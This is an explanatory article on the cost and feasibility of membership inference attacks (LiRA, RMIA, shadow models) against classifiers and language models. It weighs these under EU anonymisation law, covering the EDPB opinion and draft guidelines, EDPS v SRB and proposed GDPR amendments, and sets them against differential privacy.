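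The opinion allows owners to rely, to some extent, on an attacker's limits. Regulators may expect less resistance to attack from a model that only employees can reach than from a public one. They should also consider whether the owner used regularisation and, "crucially", effective privacy techniques such as differential privacy. But passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

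The EU's Court of Justice clarified the general test for personal data in 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about pseudonymised data, which has had the direct identifiers removed. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* explains that the court held such data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. A method of identifying people isn't reasonably likely to be used if it is illegal or impossible, or if it takes so much time, cost and labour that the real risk is insignificant. A model owner could use the same reasoning about disproportionate effort, although the case didn't concern an AI model.

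The EDPB took up the ruling in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation in July. The draft gives the cost argument little support. The EDPB notes that most known techniques run on ordinary hardware in a reasonable time. Some techniques for extracting information from aggregate data need more computing power, but attackers can rent it at a relatively affordable price. The EDPB concludes that time and cost would not generally be prohibitive, and expects AI agents to reduce both further.

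That conclusion fits a CIFAR-10 classifier, which an attacker can test with LiRA for $276, but not a language model with 400 billion parameters, where the same attack would cost about $20 billion. The draft is more open to an argument based on how hard data is to get, since it says that cost matters most when the attacker needs additional information that is scattered or hard to find. An outsider attacking a hospital's model, for example, may find it much easier to get the graphics cards than thousands of comparable patient records.

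The draft also suggests how to decide whether an inference depends on a particular person's data. The assessor compares what they can infer from two versions of the released data, one produced with the person's record and one without it. An inference that works only with the first version depends on that record. Shadow-model attacks make the same comparison, and differential privacy limits how different the two versions can be.

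Lawmakers may still change the wording. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that information shouldn't count as personal for an organisation that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. This would hold even if a later recipient could identify the person, according to the proposed text as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Under this proposal, a company with no means of attacking a model could treat it as anonymous even if it planned to pass the model to a company that could attack it. Under the EDPB's draft, the likely transfer would make the data personal for both companies.

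The EU's member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds an article on when pseudonymised data are personal. The change isn't yet law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has settled its position.

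### Many training runs can cost very little

The cost grades are based on the number of models an attack uses, and don't account for how expensive each model is. The table applies these grades to attacks on target models of very different sizes, using the rental prices and training times from earlier sections. Jebreel and colleagues reviewed only classifiers, so the language-model rows extend their scale beyond its intended use.

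| Target | Attack | Extra models | Price | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, fastest recipe | LiRA | 256 | $0.25 | High |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, slow recipe | RMIA | 4 | $4 | High |
| MNIST classifier | An attack from 2020 | 50 | $5.50 | High |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, slow recipe | LiRA | 256 | $276 | High |
| Language model, 1 billion parameters | LiRA | 128 | $69,000 | High |
| Language model, 400 billion parameters | Any attack with one shadow model | 1 | $155 million | Moderate |

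An attack that uses two shadow models counts as high-cost, yet training both with the fastest CIFAR-10 recipe costs a fifth of a cent. The threshold of two extra models is therefore unsuitable for small target models.

The MNIST row shows that this affects the review's conclusions. The attack from 2020 met the conditions on overfitting, accuracy and reliability, and failed only because it needed 50 extra models. Those models would take less than three hours to train at the speed Du and colleagues measured. If a few dollars counted as affordable, one of the 61 pairings would meet conditions 2 to 5, and the claim that no attack meets the conditions would no longer hold. That pairing would hardly be a serious threat, since the attack found a single member and the data are handwritten digits.

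Comparing the cost of an attack with the owner's training bill is also a poor guide to an attacker's decision, which depends on whether the information is worth more than it costs to get. For example, a dosing model may cost a clinic a few dollars to train, but a patient's diagnosis could be worth far more to a blackmailer. The EDPB's draft likewise says that the value of the identified data can offset the cost and effort of identifying people. It also warns against relying on an attacker's apparent lack of motive, which is hard to establish and may change.

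A high attack cost protects people much better against an attacker interested in one person than against one who tests a whole customer list, because the list attacker spreads the cost over many people. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Du and colleagues, adaptive LiRA cost $276 and tested 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would correctly flag 260 members and wrongly flag about 10 non-members, at a cost of $1.06 per member found. An attacker looking for one particular member would pay the same $276 for an average 2.6% chance of success. Attacking one person at a time would therefore cost about $10,600 per success.

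Models trained on small datasets usually take little compute to imitate, and each record tends to leave a stronger trace because there are fewer others to hide it. Attacking the largest language models with shadow models takes an enormous amount of compute, but the attacks are also weak against text that the model saw once in pre-training, so high attack costs offer the most protection where an attack would often reveal little anyway.

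### Costs that fall or that others pay

An attacker can sometimes avoid training a full set of shadow models for each target. If 256 similar targets share one set of 256 shadow models, that averages one training run per target. The attacker may also find suitable models online or pay a specialist. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company can't re-identify people itself but could easily hire someone who can, so it is still considered reasonably likely to use that method. Reuse helps less against a hospital with unusual data and a private training recipe, because few other targets would resemble the hospital's model.

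Better methods lower the cost of attacking even a single target. LiRA needed 256 training runs in 2021, and by 2025 the imitative attack found more members with about 12. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, attacking one member at a time with the newer method would cost about $370 per success instead of $10,600. LiRA itself may need fewer shadow models than usual when the target is a fine-tuned classifier. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that LiRA's results stopped improving at about 64 shadow models, with either 16 or 1,024 training examples per class. RMIA depended less on the number of models but never did better than LiRA in those tests.

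The trend doesn't mean that every model can be attacked on a small budget. A strong attack on a pre-trained language model still needs either a very large budget or unusual access, such as an intermediate checkpoint and the owner's data.

Copies of a released model can circulate for years, so an attack that is too expensive at release may become affordable while they are still in use. The EDPB's draft therefore recommends safety margins and periodic reassessment. If identification becomes likely enough, anonymous data become personal again, and whoever processes them is accountable.

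### One exposed person

An attack's average success rate can make it seem not worth running even when it is almost certain to detect a few people in the data. For example, Aerni and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 picture that LiRA detected 99.9% of the time. Exposed records can also take the least computation to attack, since Choi and colleagues needed only 5 shadow models for strongly memorised ones.

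The EDPB's opinion requires the risk to be insignificant for any data subject, and under its later draft, a technique can succeed even if it works against just one individual in a large dataset. A regulator who applied this strictly would pay little attention to the average detection rate.

However, the draft gives the example of someone who tries to infer the salaries of everyone in a large organisation. One inference is correct, but the person can't tell which, so the technique doesn't count as effective. By the same reasoning, a member whom an attack flags along with many non-members is protected, unless that member's likelihood ratio is far above the rest, because the attacker can then tell from the score which inference to trust.

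The certainty an attacker needs is a separate question from the cost of the attack. Jebreel and colleagues require 95% precision because a person can plausibly deny a less certain claim. The EDPB asks for enough confidence, in the circumstances, to treat someone differently from others. Suppose an insurer believes that an applicant has a 10% chance of having a certain illness, and an attack with 50% precision flags the applicant's record as part of a training set of patients with that illness. The applicant can still deny it, but the insurer might raise the premium anyway. Jebreel and colleagues concede that uncertain results can provide leads for further investigation.

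### Relying on the attacker's budget

The most general objection is that protection shouldn't depend on an attacker's resources. Differential privacy meets this standard because its limit on privacy loss holds however much computation the attacker uses. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) analyses an attacker who has complete information on everyone else in a database and knows the target's attributes, but not whether the target is in the database.

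Such an attacker is much stronger than any the "reasonably likely" test would normally require an owner to consider. The GDPR doesn't demand zero risk, and encryption also relies on an opponent's limited budget. But encryption gives the defender an enormous margin, because each extra bit in a well-chosen secret key doubles the work of trying every key and barely slows down the user. A shadow-model attack, however, takes only a fixed multiple of the owner's training cost, and better methods keep reducing that multiple.

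As a protection, an attacker's lack of data has a similar weakness. Haghifam and colleagues point out that when a successful attack needs many more records than the owner used for training, privacy depends heavily on what the attacker knows, which is inherently difficult to measure. The owner cannot count the records a potential attacker holds.

Differential privacy with an epsilon of 8 formally allows nearly perfect detection of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, so any protection at that rate depends on known attacks failing. A guarantee strong enough to prevent this can make the model much less accurate. On the skin-lesion images that Bao and Bindschaedler tested, private fine-tuning lowered accuracy by at least 18 percentage points, and a clinic could reasonably decide that wrong diagnoses would harm more patients than an attack would. On CIFAR-10, the loss with a pre-trained network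 was at most about half a percentage point, which is much harder to call disproportionate.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides accept that LiRA needs hundreds of training runs to reach full strength and that good training makes it less effective on average. They disagree about which risks an owner should have to rule out. Jebreel and colleagues ask whether an ordinary attacker with reasonable resources could use a published attack to become nearly certain that someone is in the data. Researchers who favour formal guarantees ask what the best possible attack, even one that doesn't exist yet, could reveal about the most exposed person.

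The dispute is also about who should bear the harm if an owner misjudges the risk of attack. An owner who relies on the high cost of attacks leaves the people in the data exposed if a cheap method appears later. Adopting differential privacy gives the model's users worse predictions, even if no attack ever comes. In medicine, the two groups may be the same people, and the right choice depends on how much accuracy the model would lose and how harmful exposure would be.

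Better experiments could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could add easily memorised records to sensitive training data, train accurate, well-regularised models on it, and then try to identify those records with a budget of a few hundred dollars. If the attacks failed, the argument against differential privacy would be stronger and wouldn't depend on the attacker's budget. If they succeeded, the large number of training runs an attack needs would do little to protect the people whose records it exposed.
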